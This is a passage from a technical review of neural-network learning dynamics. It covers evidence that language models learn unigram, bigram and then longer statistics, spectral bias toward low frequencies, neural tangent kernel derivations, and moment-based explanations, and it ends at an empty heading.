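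They tested the models on about 78,000 words from real, rather than synthetic, sentences that none of the models had trained on. For each word, they compared the model's log-probability with the log-probability from n-gram counts, for n from 1 to 5. In every family of models, the correlation with unigrams peaked first during training, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on for increasing n. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

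From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 newly trained models correlated at 0.93 or higher with one another, even across architectures. The order of learning is therefore unlikely to depend on attention, which neither Mamba nor RWKV uses in the way a transformer does. The experiment also avoids a weakness of the Pythia test because it uses ordinary sentences, which contain no impossible sequences that might disrupt a half-trained model's predictions.

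Two effects blur the differences between the correlation curves. First, n-gram probabilities of different orders are correlated with one another, since a common word tends to be likely in most contexts. Second, when a five-word sequence never occurs in the training text, the method uses the count for a shorter sequence, so some of the "5-gram" probabilities are really trigram or bigram ones. The successive peaks are still visible, which supports the claim that the ordering holds on average.

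### Bigram knowledge after the bigram phase

When a model stops behaving like a bigram table, it may have lost the bigram frequencies or may be combining them with other information. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, investigated this by looking for a small part of a trained model that makes bigram predictions by itself. They froze the model's parameters and trained a mask over them, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that gradually settle at one extreme or the other. Parameters with a mask value of 0 are switched off. The mask's loss was

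loss = cross-entropy with the bigram distribution + λ × (average mask value)

where a larger λ leaves fewer parameters switched on.

In language models of up to about a billion parameters, researchers have found subnetworks whose losses on individual tokens had a correlation above 0.95 with those of a bigram model. Subnetworks with about 10 million parameters, excluding embeddings, came close to the best match with the bigram model, regardless of the full model's size. For the fully trained Pythia model with a billion parameters, the best subnetwork reached a correlation of 0.987, while the full model's correlation was only 0.632. Switching off the subnetwork badly damaged the full model's predictions, so the trained model still depends on parameters that can produce bigram predictions, even though its predictions have moved well away from those of a bigram model.

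Chang and Bergen found bigram subnetworks at every checkpoint they tried. In the billion-parameter model, these were most compact at about step 4,000 of 143,000, when half a million parameters could reach a correlation of 0.949, compared with 0.919 at the end of training. Biderman and colleagues summarise these results as evidence that language models learn a bigram subnetwork early in training. Step 4,000 is early, but it is more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigram ones, so bigram learning apparently continues while the model is already using longer contexts.

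Training a mask is itself a form of learning, and it can extract some bigram behaviour even from a randomly initialised network. The correlations were lower in that case, though inserting embeddings from a trained model could make them high. Finding a good subnetwork therefore doesn't prove that the full model had organised its bigram knowledge in that form. The damage from switching off the subnetwork is stronger evidence that its parameters matter.

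### Interactions among tokens at any distance

N-gram tests leave out dependencies between words that are far apart. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, used a different kind of order that includes them. They describe a distribution over texts as

p(s) ∝ exp(−sum of terms)

and call a term an interaction of order k if it depends jointly on k tokens, wherever in the text they are. A distribution with interactions up to order three can link a verb to a distant subject and object, but it has no further term that depends on four words at once.

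They built a simplified transformer to produce text with a limited order of interaction. Its attention weights do not depend on the input, and it squares the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Squaring multiplies pairs of inputs together, so each added layer roughly doubles the order that the network can represent, up to a maximum of 2^(n−1) + 1 for n layers. They trained versions with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and sampled a clone of the data from each. The samples become more coherent with depth, although even the four-layer network produced sentences such as "One day, Lily smelled and nice."

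They then trained a standard four-layer transformer on the original stories to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. During training, they measured its loss on each clone.

| Layers in the network that made the clone | Highest order of interaction | When the loss on the clone stopped improving much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | about 10,000 steps |
| 4 | 9 | about 30,000 steps |
| 6 | 33 | still falling at 100,000 steps |

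The losses on all the clones fell quickly and stayed nearly equal until about step 6,000. The transformer's early progress therefore came from interactions that all the clones share, those of order three or lower. The same pattern appeared on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and in a small GPT-style model that predicts the next word, whose loss on low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps.

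The main weakness is the sampling. The team made each clone by starting with real sentences from the test set and repeatedly replacing words, and they acknowledge that some of the original correlations may survive. Increasing the rounds of replacement from 20 to 70 hardly changed the loss, which suggests that any remaining correlations are small. The comparison also cannot show whether the model learned pairs before triples, because even the lowest-order clone includes third-order interactions.

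In one experiment, researchers trained a simplified three-layer transformer on artificial data with only fourth-order interactions, in sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of ten. The model's loss first levelled off at that of the best two-token approximation to the data, then at that of the best three-token approximation, before the model finally learned the full distribution. The last layer's weights changed first, then the middle layer's, then the first layer's.

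Rende and colleagues explain this sequence in a two-layer version where each token is a single number. The prediction for the hidden token x₀ is

y₀ = Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ + Σⱼ aⱼ(Σₖ Bⱼₖxₖ)²

with last-layer weights a and first-layer weights B. If B is zero, changing it slightly has no first-order effect on the output, because it enters only through a square. The gradient on B is therefore zero, while the gradient on a is not. The last layer can start immediately on the best linear prediction, which depends only on covariances. Whether small values of B then grow or shrink depends on the third-order moments of the data. The calculation gives no estimate of how long each stage lasts.

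### Counting within a sequence

In the Pythia experiment, early predictions relied on frequencies that were the same throughout the training data. Other experiments change the frequencies from one sequence to the next, so a model must estimate them from the current sequence. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated each training sequence from a newly drawn Markov chain. To predict well, a model has to find earlier occurrences of the current token in the sequence and count which tokens followed them.

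Their transformers began with uniform predictions. They then predicted each token according to its frequency in the sequence so far, which is better than guessing but ignores the order of the tokens, before switching rapidly to the correct bigram method. The researchers also found evidence that the availability of the simpler unigram solution may delay the bigram one. If so, low-order statistics can sometimes hinder the learning of higher-order ones rather than help it.

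In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, parameter settings that predict from a shorter context than the data requires are near-stationary points of the loss, where the gradient is almost zero. This offers a reason why training would pause at such solutions.

The gradient for a parameter θᵢ is the average, over contexts, of the prediction error multiplied by the parameter's effect on the logarithm of the prediction:

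∂L/∂θᵢ = E[⟨p_θ − p, ∂ log p_θ/∂θᵢ⟩]

Here p_θ is the model's distribution for the next token and p is the true one. Suppose "c" follows "ab" with probability 0.9 and "db" with probability 0.1, and the two contexts are equally common. The best predictor that uses only the last token gives "c" a probability of 0.5 in both. Its error, p_θ − p, is −0.4 after "ab" and +0.4 after "db". If changing a parameter has the same effect in both contexts, the two contributions to its gradient cancel.

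To distinguish the two contexts, this transformer would need an attention head (a unit that copies information from other positions) to fetch the token before last, and second-layer weights to use it. At the setting Varre and colleagues constructed, both the head's output and those weights are zero. Changing either alone has no effect, so neither receives a gradient. The first layer in Rende and colleagues' model is stuck for a similar reason.

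The cancellation is exact only in a limit. At the setting that counts k-grams, the size of the gradient is of order

√c · E[‖p̂ₖ − pₖ‖²] + T√c · e^(−c)

where T is the length of the sequence, c sets the scale of the weights, p̂ₖ is the k-gram estimate from counts in the sequence, and pₖ is the true k-gram probability. Longer sequences make the counts more accurate, which shrinks the first term, and larger weights shrink the second. Real sequences and weights are finite. In experiments with sequences of 32 tokens and a vocabulary of five, however, the same transformer still learned trigram data in distinct stages. At first both heads attended to all earlier tokens equally. Later both attended to the previous token, and the loss stayed nearly flat for a long time. Finally one head moved to the token before that, and the loss dropped.

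This explains why training lingers at short-context solutions better than it explains why training reaches them in a particular order. Varre and colleagues note that, under certain assumptions, their argument also covers predictors that skip the last token and use only the one before it. In their data, the last token is on average no more informative than the one before it. The architecture may favor the last token because the second layer can read the current token directly, so matching on it takes only one working head. Matching on the token before last takes two, one for the current context and another for the earlier contexts.

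### A grammar with calculable losses

Natural language also has structure that no fixed-length n-gram captures. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied when transformers begin to use it. The study used an artificial grammar simple enough that the loss at each stage can be calculated exactly or approximately.

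The grammar starts from one symbol and expands it over three levels. Each symbol becomes two or three symbols on the level below, with equal probability. Each level has eight possible symbols, and each symbol has 2 possible expansions into pairs and 16 into triples. The network receives only the bottom row, which has between 8 and 27 tokens, and has to predict its last token. Parley tested the networks on sentences in which every expansion is a triple, which make up only about one in 8,000 training sentences.

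A uniform guess among eight tokens has a loss of ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The first plateau came at about 1.21. At this stage, the network used the two preceding tokens but could not tell how the sentence was divided. If the sentence ends in abc, those three tokens may be one triple, or bc may be a pair that happens to follow a. Given a and b, each reading allows about two candidates for the last token. Confusing the readings leaves up to four candidates, with some overlap, and Parley calculates the resulting loss as

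ln 2 + ¾ ln 2 ≈ 1.21

He calls this stage bigram–trigram confusion. The next plateau came at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of a predictor that uses the fact that the last three tokens form a triple. To reach it, the network had to use earlier tokens as evidence. Parley trained linear classifiers on the network's activations and found that, at this stage, they had begun to identify the hidden symbol behind the second-to-last triple. If the sentence ends with two valid triples in a row, the final three tokens are very likely to be a genuine triple.

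The network used the grammar's higher levels only after this. Parley's representative checkpoints for the stages are at 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152 steps, although these steps do not mark exactly when each stage began. In the first stage, only the first few layers contributed to the prediction. Later, the middle layers represented the highest-level symbols, and the layers after them used those symbols to refine the prediction.

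The experiment supports the view that the network broadly learns local statistics before grammatical structure. It does not show whether the network learns bigrams before trigrams, because the first plateau already involves both. It also trains the network only on the last token of each sentence, which makes the stages easier to interpret but differs from ordinary language modelling.

A related grammar suggests why the higher levels take longer. In Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, every symbol expands into the same number of symbols, and each has m possible expansions. A network can discover that two expansions come from the same symbol because they occur in similar surroundings. But the surroundings of a higher-level symbol are further away in the tree, and each intervening choice among m expansions weakens the correlation. The number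 of training sentences needed to learn the hidden symbols at level ℓ is roughly

P ≈ v · m^(ℓ+2)

where v is the number of symbols on each level. With m = 4, each level up requires four times as many sentences. The order here follows from the strength of the correlation, which falls with distance in the tree. The number of tokens involved in a pattern is not what determines the delay. Korchinski and colleagues also show that if a network predicts its own representations of hidden symbols in place of tokens, the required number stays near v · m³ at every level, apart from logarithmic factors.

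### Frequent trigrams and rare bigrams

The experiments on real text all measure averages and do not track individual n-grams. They are evidence that a model's predictions as a whole resemble unigram predictions first, then bigram, then trigram, but they do not show that a model learns every bigram before any trigram, which is probably false.

Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 models on about 524,000 tokens per step (512 sequences of 1,024 tokens). By step 80, when the different architectures already agreed closely, a model would have seen a trigram that occurs once in 10,000 tokens more than 4,000 times, and a bigram that occurs once in ten million tokens about four times. The model seems unlikely to learn the bigram first, unless it could infer the pair from similar words.

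The averages hide such cases because text sampled from a bigram model consists mostly of common pairs, so rare pairs have little effect on the loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues, cited by Biderman and colleagues, found that a smooth average loss can hide sudden improvements on particular skills unless the loss is broken down by type of example. The late peak in the quality of bigram subnetworks also suggests that the phases overlap within one model, although it does not show which bigrams the model was still learning.

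Frequency is also difficult to separate from order in text. Every occurrence of "as well as" contains "as well" and "well as", so a trigram can never be more common than the pairs inside it. A learner that acquired the most frequent patterns first would therefore tend to learn shorter patterns earlier on average, as observed, even if it had no preference for short patterns. Biderman and colleagues raise a bias towards frequent patterns as an alternative explanation, and it is especially plausible for language.

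A fair comparison would need bigrams that are not part of the trigrams, and trigrams that add information beyond their own bigrams. "As well as" qualifies if "as" is much more likely after "as well" than after "well" in general, because a model cannot then predict it correctly from bigrams alone. Pythia's checkpoints are public, and the search index that Michaelov and colleagues used can count any sequence of words in the Pile. Researchers could group n-grams by frequency and by how much the extra word of context changes the prediction, then record when the model's probabilities for each group approach their values in the training text. If n-gram length itself matters, the model should still learn bigrams first when the two groups are equally frequent and informative.

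## Spectral bias: low frequencies before high ones

The frequencies in spectral bias are those of the learned function, not of tokens in a text. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call them response frequencies to distinguish them from the frequencies of patterns within an image. A sharp edge gives an image high frequencies because brightness changes abruptly from one pixel to the next. A classifier has high response frequencies if slightly changing the brightness of a few pixels can change its answer. Ricci and colleagues compared the amplitudes and phases of patterns within images, so their results are not direct evidence about spectral bias.

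### Fitting a sum of sine waves

Two teams found spectral bias at about the same time, as *Spectral methods* (2026) recounts. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to fit a sum of ten sine waves:

λ(z) = Σᵢ Aᵢ sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ)

The frequencies kᵢ were the multiples of 5 from 5 to 50, and the phases φᵢ were random. The network had six layers of 256 neurons with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The team trained it on 200 evenly spaced values of z between 0 and 1, using all 200 at every step so that the randomness of small batches could not affect the order of learning. Every 100 steps, they computed the Fourier transform of the network's output, which gives the size of each wave in it, and compared each size with the target's. They trained for 80,000 steps and averaged the results of ten runs.

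The network learned the slow waves first. In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so the fastest wave contributed 100 times as much to the squared error at the start as the slowest. The network still learned the slow waves first, whereas a method that removed the largest errors first would have started with the fast ones.

Xu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 8,000 neurons and the smooth tanh activation to fit sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x at 201 evenly spaced points. They tracked the relative error in the output's Fourier coefficient at each of the three frequencies. The error fell very quickly for sin x, much more slowly for sin 3x, and more slowly still for sin 5x.

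### Testing the order on images

A full Fourier transform over the 784 input dimensions of an MNIST image is impractical, so Xu and colleagues smoothed the labels instead. For each image, they averaged the labels of similar images, giving more weight to closer ones. This average is the low-frequency part of the labels, and the remainder is the high-frequency part. They split the network's outputs in the same way and compared the two errors during training. The low-frequency error fell much faster for a fully connected network on MNIST, and for both a small convolutional network and the much larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The result held for every cutoff between low and high frequencies that they tried.

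Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the labels for two MNIST digit classes and trained a network on the corrupted labels. A low-frequency wave made the network worse at predicting the clean labels of new images. With a high-frequency wave, its error on clean labels dropped early in training and then rose as it began to fit the wave. Increasing the high-frequency wave's amplitude hardly affected the lowest error the network reached.

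Learning low frequencies first helps with these datasets because most of the variation in their labels is at low frequencies. It does not help with the parity function, which is the product of d inputs that are each +1 or −1. This function changes sign whenever any one input does. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs for d = 10. A sample this small contains low-frequency patterns that are absent from the full function. The trained network's Fourier coefficients were wrong at almost every frequency, and they conclude that the network had fitted these accidental patterns first.

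### Deriving the order from the neural tangent kernel

We can derive the order for a network whose parameters stay close to their initial values θ₀. Its output is then nearly linear in the parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. The network can still be a very non-linear function of x.

Let rⱼ be the error on training example j (the output minus the target), and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. One step of gradient descent changes the parameters by −η Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ; θ₀). Substituting this into the approximation, the output on example i changes by

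−η Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x. If we write the errors as a vector r and the values of K as a matrix, each step gives

r(t+1) = (I − ηK) r(t)

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training examples that K rescales without changing its shape. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, κ (which has nothing to do with the cumulants written with the same letter). Each step multiplies the pattern by 1 − ηκ, so the amount c of the pattern left after t steps is

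c(t) = (1 − ηκ)ᵗ c(0) ≈ exp(−ηκt) c(0)

With η = 0.1, a pattern with eigenvalue 1 falls to 10% of its initial size after ln(10)/0.1 ≈ 23 steps. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 needs about 2,300 steps, and after 23 steps it still has 98% of its initial size. Raising the learning rate makes both patterns shrink faster, but the second still takes much longer than the first, and training becomes unstable once η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

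The time to reach 10% does not depend on c(0). This agrees with Rahaman and colleagues, who found that larger amplitudes did not make the network learn the high-frequency waves sooner. The match is only suggestive, because they used the Adam optimiser and did not keep the network close to its linear approximation.

This derivation is a simple case of the gradient account. An error pattern of length 1 with eigenvalue κ produces a gradient of length √κ, so patterns with small eigenvalues produce small gradients. But the same eigenvalues appear in Bayesian inference with this kernel, so the ordering alone does not favour the gradient account over the Bayesian one.

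### Why smooth patterns have large eigenvalues

Multiplying by K replaces the error at each point with a weighted sum of the errors at all points. Nearby inputs usually have similar gradients, so nearby points get the largest weights. Neighbouring errors have the same sign and add up if the error varies slowly, but if it varies quickly, positive and negative errors cancel and the eigenvalue is small.

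Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, give exact eigenvalues for a very wide two-layer ReLU network that trains only its first layer, with inputs on a circle. If x and z are the angles of two inputs, the kernel is

K(x, z) = (1/4π)(cos(x − z) + 1)(π − |x − z|)

where |x − z| is the shorter way round the circle. K is ½ when the inputs are identical and 0 when they are on opposite sides. If the inputs are spread evenly, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines, because K depends only on the angle between the inputs. Above the lowest frequencies, the eigenvalue for frequency k is roughly proportional to 1/k². Frequency 50 therefore takes about 100 times as many steps as frequency 5. For inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, the time grows as k^d, so in three dimensions the same comparison gives a factor of about 1,000.

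Basri and colleagues trained deeper networks, with three and seven layers, and found the same growth rates at high frequencies. But depth weakens the bias at low frequencies. The eigenvalues of deep networks imply that, unlike shallow networks, they learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5.

The exponent varies between models. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) solves a simple model exactly and finds that the highest frequency learned after n iterations grows as the fourth root of n. Doubling this frequency takes 16 times as many iterations, compared with four times as many for the two-layer network on the circle.

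### When the network does not stay near its linear approximation

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a very wide network with conventional initial weights stays close to its linear approximation, because tiny changes to many weights add up to a large change in output. Such a network hardly changes its internal representations, so it lacks the feature learning that makes ordinary networks efficient. Basri and colleagues proved that the derivation also holds for deep networks of finite width, but their proof requires the width to grow at least as fast as the 24th power of the number of training examples, a condition no real network meets.

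Xu and colleagues' argument does not use the kernel. A tanh neuron with a small input weight rises gradually across a wide range of inputs, so it contains very little high-frequency variation. They proved that in a network with one hidden layer, for almost all sufficiently small input weights, the loss at a lower frequency has a larger gradient than the loss at a higher one. The exceptions become exponentially rare as the weights shrink. The proof covers the start of training from small weights, but not training after the weights have grown. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the approach to deeper networks and later stages of training, again using the smoothness of the network's function.

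Rahaman and colleagues also found that when they changed all of a trained network's parameters slightly in a random direction, the high frequencies in its output deteriorated much more than the low ones. They infer that the parameters that produce high frequencies occupy a small volume of parameter space. This finding fits the loss–complexity account better than the kernel derivation does, because that account measures a solution's complexity by the volume that nearby parameters occupy.

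### Uneven data

Data are rarely spread evenly, and networks learn faster where they are denser. Basri and colleagues showed that, on a circle whose regions differ in density, the time needed to learn a wave of frequency k in a region is proportional to k²/p, where p is the density of training examples there. In an experiment with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, the learning speeds were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89. On a sphere, density had a smaller effect than expected. For example, the network learned only about three times as fast in a region with four times the density, a shortfall the researchers attribute to imperfect sampling.

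A network can therefore learn a high frequency in a dense region before a low one in a sparse region. Suppose one region is nine times as dense as another. Learning a wave of frequency 10 in the dense region takes time proportional to 100/9 ≈ 11, while learning a wave of frequency 4 in the sparse region takes time proportional to 16. Basri and colleagues observed this reversal in an experiment. Their network needed 40 epochs (passes through the data) to fit the slow wave in a sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave in a dense region. Within each region, the network still fitted the slow wave first.

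This causes a problem for early stopping, the practice of ending training before a network fits the noise in its data. By the time the network has learned the real pattern in sparse regions, it may have fitted high-frequency noise in dense ones.

The calculation on the circle assumes that density is constant within each region. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that two-layer networks also have a low-frequency bias on more general uneven data.

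### Sine-wave inputs and curved data

Engineers can change the order in which a network learns frequencies by giving it cos(wx) and sin(wx) for many values of w instead of the number x. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) analyses a simple version in which the values of w are random. If these values are centred on zero, the network learns low frequencies first. If they are centred on another value μ, it learns frequencies near μ before low ones. The paper concludes that networks favour the directions in which their inputs vary most, and that these correspond to low frequencies only for some inputs. It derives this for very deep networks near their linear approximation.

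Spectral bias matters in physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation. It can prevent overfitting in some tasks, but it hinders learning when the solution contains fine detail (*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, 2026). *Operator-informed initialization for Fourier features physics-informed neural networks* (2026) proposes choosing the initial sine-wave inputs to suit the equation.

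Data can have a similar effect without any deliberate encoding. Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs along a flower-shaped curve with L petals, whose distance from the centre at position z was

R(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz)

The network received the two coordinates of each point and had to fit waves of frequency 20 to 200 along the curve. The spectral bias was weaker when the curve had more petals. With 20 petals, the wave sin(40πz) completes 20 cycles along the curve, but it equals 2(R − 1), where R is the distance from the centre. The network therefore only has to learn a simple function of that distance, which varies slowly across the plane even though it varies quickly along the curve.

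### Activation functions

*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) found spectral bias in networks with ReLU, tanh and sine activations, but not with a "hat" activation, a triangular bump that is zero outside a short interval. In shallow ReLU networks, the bias grew stronger as the width increased from 500 to 8,000 neurons. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (2022) reports that ReLU, Gaussian and sine networks trained on a sum of six waves all learned low frequencies first, but the difference in learning speed between low and high frequencies depended on both the activation and the initial weights.

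Researchers disagree about how smoother activations affect spectral bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) argues that ReLU weakens the bias because its sharp corner helps a network represent non-smooth functions. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) lists smoothed versions of ReLU among the changes that reduce the bias. The kernel derivation supports the first view, since a smoother kernel's eigenvalues fall faster with frequency. But the scale of the initial weights also affects the kernel, so the results of comparing activations can differ with that scale.

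Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) learn their activation functions during training, which gives them some control over frequency. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that spectral bias returns in KANs when their inputs are correlated over time. It measures the bias by the gap between the eigenvalues for low and high frequencies.

### Penalising errors in derivatives

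A loss that penalises errors in a function's derivative gives more weight to high frequencies. The derivative of sin(kx) is k cos(kx), so an error at frequency k counts k² times as much as in the ordinary squared loss. When the data cover the circle evenly, this multiplies the learning rate for that frequency by k². The eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/k², so the two effects cancel and the network should learn most frequencies at about the same speed. Penalising errors in the second derivative gives a factor of k⁴, which should reverse the order, with the network learning frequency 50 about 100 times as fast as frequency 5.

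These predictions depend on how quickly the eigenvalues fall, and an experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that a derivative penalty is not always enough. They trained a network to solve Poisson's equation, −u″ = g, by minimising

∫ (½h′(x)² − g(x)h(x)) dx

plus a penalty at the boundary, where h is the network's output. Apart from boundary terms and a constant, this integral is half the squared error in the derivative. The network still learned low frequencies first. A likely reason is that its eigenvalues fell faster than 1/k², so the extra weight on high frequencies could not make up the difference.

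The Jacobi method, a standard way of solving the same equation, repeatedly updates the value at each grid point from the values of its neighbours. In the same experiment, it removed high-frequency errors first. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a network and finishing with the Jacobi method. They found that switching too early leaves the Jacobi method with large low-frequency errors to remove, while switching too late wastes time training the network on high frequencies.

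### Frequency order and moment order

The frequency order concerns the function a network learns, while the moment order concerns its inputs, and neither implies the other. In their sine-wave experiment, Rahaman and colleagues used the same 200 input points for every target, so the moments of the inputs carried no information about which waves the target contained. The perceptron of Refinetti and colleagues used cumulants of increasing order as it rotated a straight boundary, but rotating a function does not make it vary faster.

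Spectral bias and the bias toward low-order statistics often predict the same learning order. For example, the parity function of d inputs has a high frequency. It is also the product of all d inputs, so a network can detect it only through a high-order moment. Both biases therefore predict that a network will learn it late.

The orderings come apart when a network receives sine-wave inputs. Suppose it receives cos(wx) and sin(wx) for whole numbers w near 20, with x spread evenly over a full cycle. The fast wave cos(20x) is then one of the inputs, and the network can learn it from the covariance between that input and the target. The slow wave cos(x) is uncorrelated with every input. To produce it, the network has to combine products of inputs:

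cos(x) = cos(21x) cos(20x) + sin(21x) sin(20x)

Detecting the slow wave requires averaging the product of the target and two inputs, which is a third-order moment if we count the target as another coordinate. The moment ordering therefore puts the fast wave first, while an ordering by frequency in x puts the slow wave first. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* supports the moment ordering here, since it finds that networks with such inputs learn frequencies near the centre of the encoding before low ones. One could defend spectral bias by measuring frequency in the encoded inputs, because cos(20x) is linear in them, but then a claim about frequency has no definite meaning until we specify the coordinates.

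Biderman and colleagues describe a case that neither theory clearly covers. OpenFold, a retrained version of AlphaFold 2, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. During training, it seems to learn one spatial dimension after another. Early checkpoints predict shapes close to the best flattened versions of the final prediction, as principal component analysis would compute them. This resembles learning from covariances, because principal components come from a covariance matrix. However, the covariance here is among atom positions in the network's output, whereas the moment ordering concerns the inputs.

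## The account from gradient magnitude

SGD moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient, so a statistic that contributes more to the gradient should influence the network sooner. The kernel derivation of spectral bias is a simple case of this reasoning, which also applies to the statistics of the inputs. At the start of training, a high-order statistic's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by several small numbers, while a low-order statistic's is multiplied by few or none.

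### One neuron, order by order

Refinetti and colleagues worked this out for the perceptron that separates two rectangles. Let w be its weights, s the weighted sum w·x of its inputs (up to a fixed scaling factor), σ its S-shaped response curve, and y the correct label, +1 or −1. If the loss is the squared error and the steps are very small, the weights change as

dw/dt = η E[(y − σ(s)) σ′(s) x]

Near s = 0 we can replace the curve with a polynomial in s. The right-hand side then becomes a sum of terms of the form E[sⁿx] and E[y sⁿx]. Since s is a weighted sum of inputs, sⁿx contains products of n + 1 input coordinates, each multiplied by n weights. The expectations of these products are moments of order n + 1, so when the weights are small, each higher order contributes less.

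At order **n = 0**, only E[yx] remains, because the inputs average to zero over both classes together. E[yx] equals Δ/2, where Δ is the difference between the two class means. The weights grow in the direction of Δ, and no term at this order limits their growth.

**n = 1.** The second moments now enter:

dw/dt = aΔ − bCw

Here a and b are positive constants and C is the matrix of second moments over all the inputs. Growth stops when bCw = aΔ. It is not obvious how C could help to separate the classes, since it mixes them together. But it can be split into C = S + ¼ΔΔᵀ, where S is the covariance within each class (the same for both rectangles). The vector ΔΔᵀw always points along Δ, so Sw must point along Δ too, and

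w ∝ S⁻¹Δ

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and the variance within each class is 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. At n = 0 the neuron weights both coordinates equally. Fisher's discriminant gives the second coordinate four times the weight of the first, because the second is less noisy.

At n = 2, the third moments enter but add no new information, because each rectangle is symmetric about its centre. Its third cumulants are therefore zero, and its mean and covariance determine its third moments. The extra terms are all proportional to Δ or Cw, so Fisher's discriminant still solves the equation. If the classes were skewed, third cumulants could enter here.

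**n = 3.** The fourth moments enter. Most of their content again follows from means and covariances, and what remains is the fourth cumulant within the classes, K. The weights now settle where

c₁Δ = c₂Sw + c₃K(w, w, w)

K(w, w, w) is the vector whose i-th entry is the sum of K(i,j,k,l) wⱼwₖwₗ over j, k and l. For Gaussian classes K is zero, and the neuron stays at Fisher's discriminant however many orders we include. For the rectangles, Refinetti and colleagues treat c₃ as small and find a correction proportional to −S⁻¹K(w, w, w), evaluated at Fisher's weights. This correction produces the boundary's final tilt. When they used the whole fourth moment instead of the cumulant, the correction pointed the wrong way.

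In simulation, the perceptron's weights had moved from Δ towards Fisher's discriminant by about step 8,000. Perceptrons trained on Gaussian copies of the rectangles fell behind the original perceptron in the expected order, starting with the one whose copy matched only the rectangles' means.

The algebra finds only where the weights would settle if the expansion stopped at each order, so the simulation is needed to show that the neuron visits these points in turn. The expansion is most accurate when s is small, but the simulated perceptron's initial weights made s about 1 in magnitude. Refinetti and colleagues say the analysis does not readily extend even to two-layer networks.

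### The loss as a sum over moments

Belrose and colleagues give a looser argument that applies to networks of any size. Hold the parameters fixed, treat the loss as a function of the input, expand it around the mean input μ, and average over the data. With a single input coordinate this gives

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (L″(μ)/2!) E[(x − μ)²] + (L‴(μ)/3!) E[(x − μ)³] + …

With many coordinates, the sum runs over every moment about the mean, each multiplied by the matching partial derivative of the loss. If the first few terms approximate a network's loss well, only the first few orders of statistics can affect that loss much.

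Belrose and colleagues argue that the early terms dominate at first. They scale the inputs so that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, which means that multiplying a product by another coordinate never makes it larger. The number of moments grows exponentially with the order, but for independent coordinates they expect the size of the moments to fall exponentially, which roughly compensates. The higher terms are then reduced by the factorials, whose reciprocals are 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and 1/120 for orders two to five. During training, the derivatives of the loss become correlated with the moments of the data, which makes the higher terms larger. Belrose and colleagues think it natural for the second-order term to become important first, then the third, and each later term in turn. They also suggest that gradient descent first reduces the terms that account for most of the loss, and moves on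 when it can no longer reduce them easily.

The argument assumes that the loss equals its Taylor series over the whole range of the inputs. This is false for ReLU networks, although smooth functions can approximate ReLU as closely as we like. It also assumes bounded inputs, which images and text satisfy. The assumption that the higher derivatives are "reasonably well-behaved" at the start of training is more doubtful. CIFAR-10 images have nearly four trillion distinct fourth-order moments, and dividing the fourth-order terms by 24, as the Taylor series does, does little to offset their number unless the derivatives are very small.

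The higher-order terms are probably small in a sensibly initialised network. If the loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum s with mean zero, all the moments of order n combine into a single term proportional to E[sⁿ]/n!. When s is Gaussian with variance 1, this is 1/2 at second order and 3/24 = 1/8 at fourth order, so the terms do shrink, but only by a factor of four between these orders.

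The argument leaves out that a loss can have a sizeable fourth-order term without depending on anything beyond the covariance. In the same example, the Gaussian's fourth moment is 3 only because its variance is 1. The argument also leaves out that SGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and a large term in the loss can have a small gradient. Belrose and colleagues offer the expansion as motivation, not as a proof.

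### The information exponent

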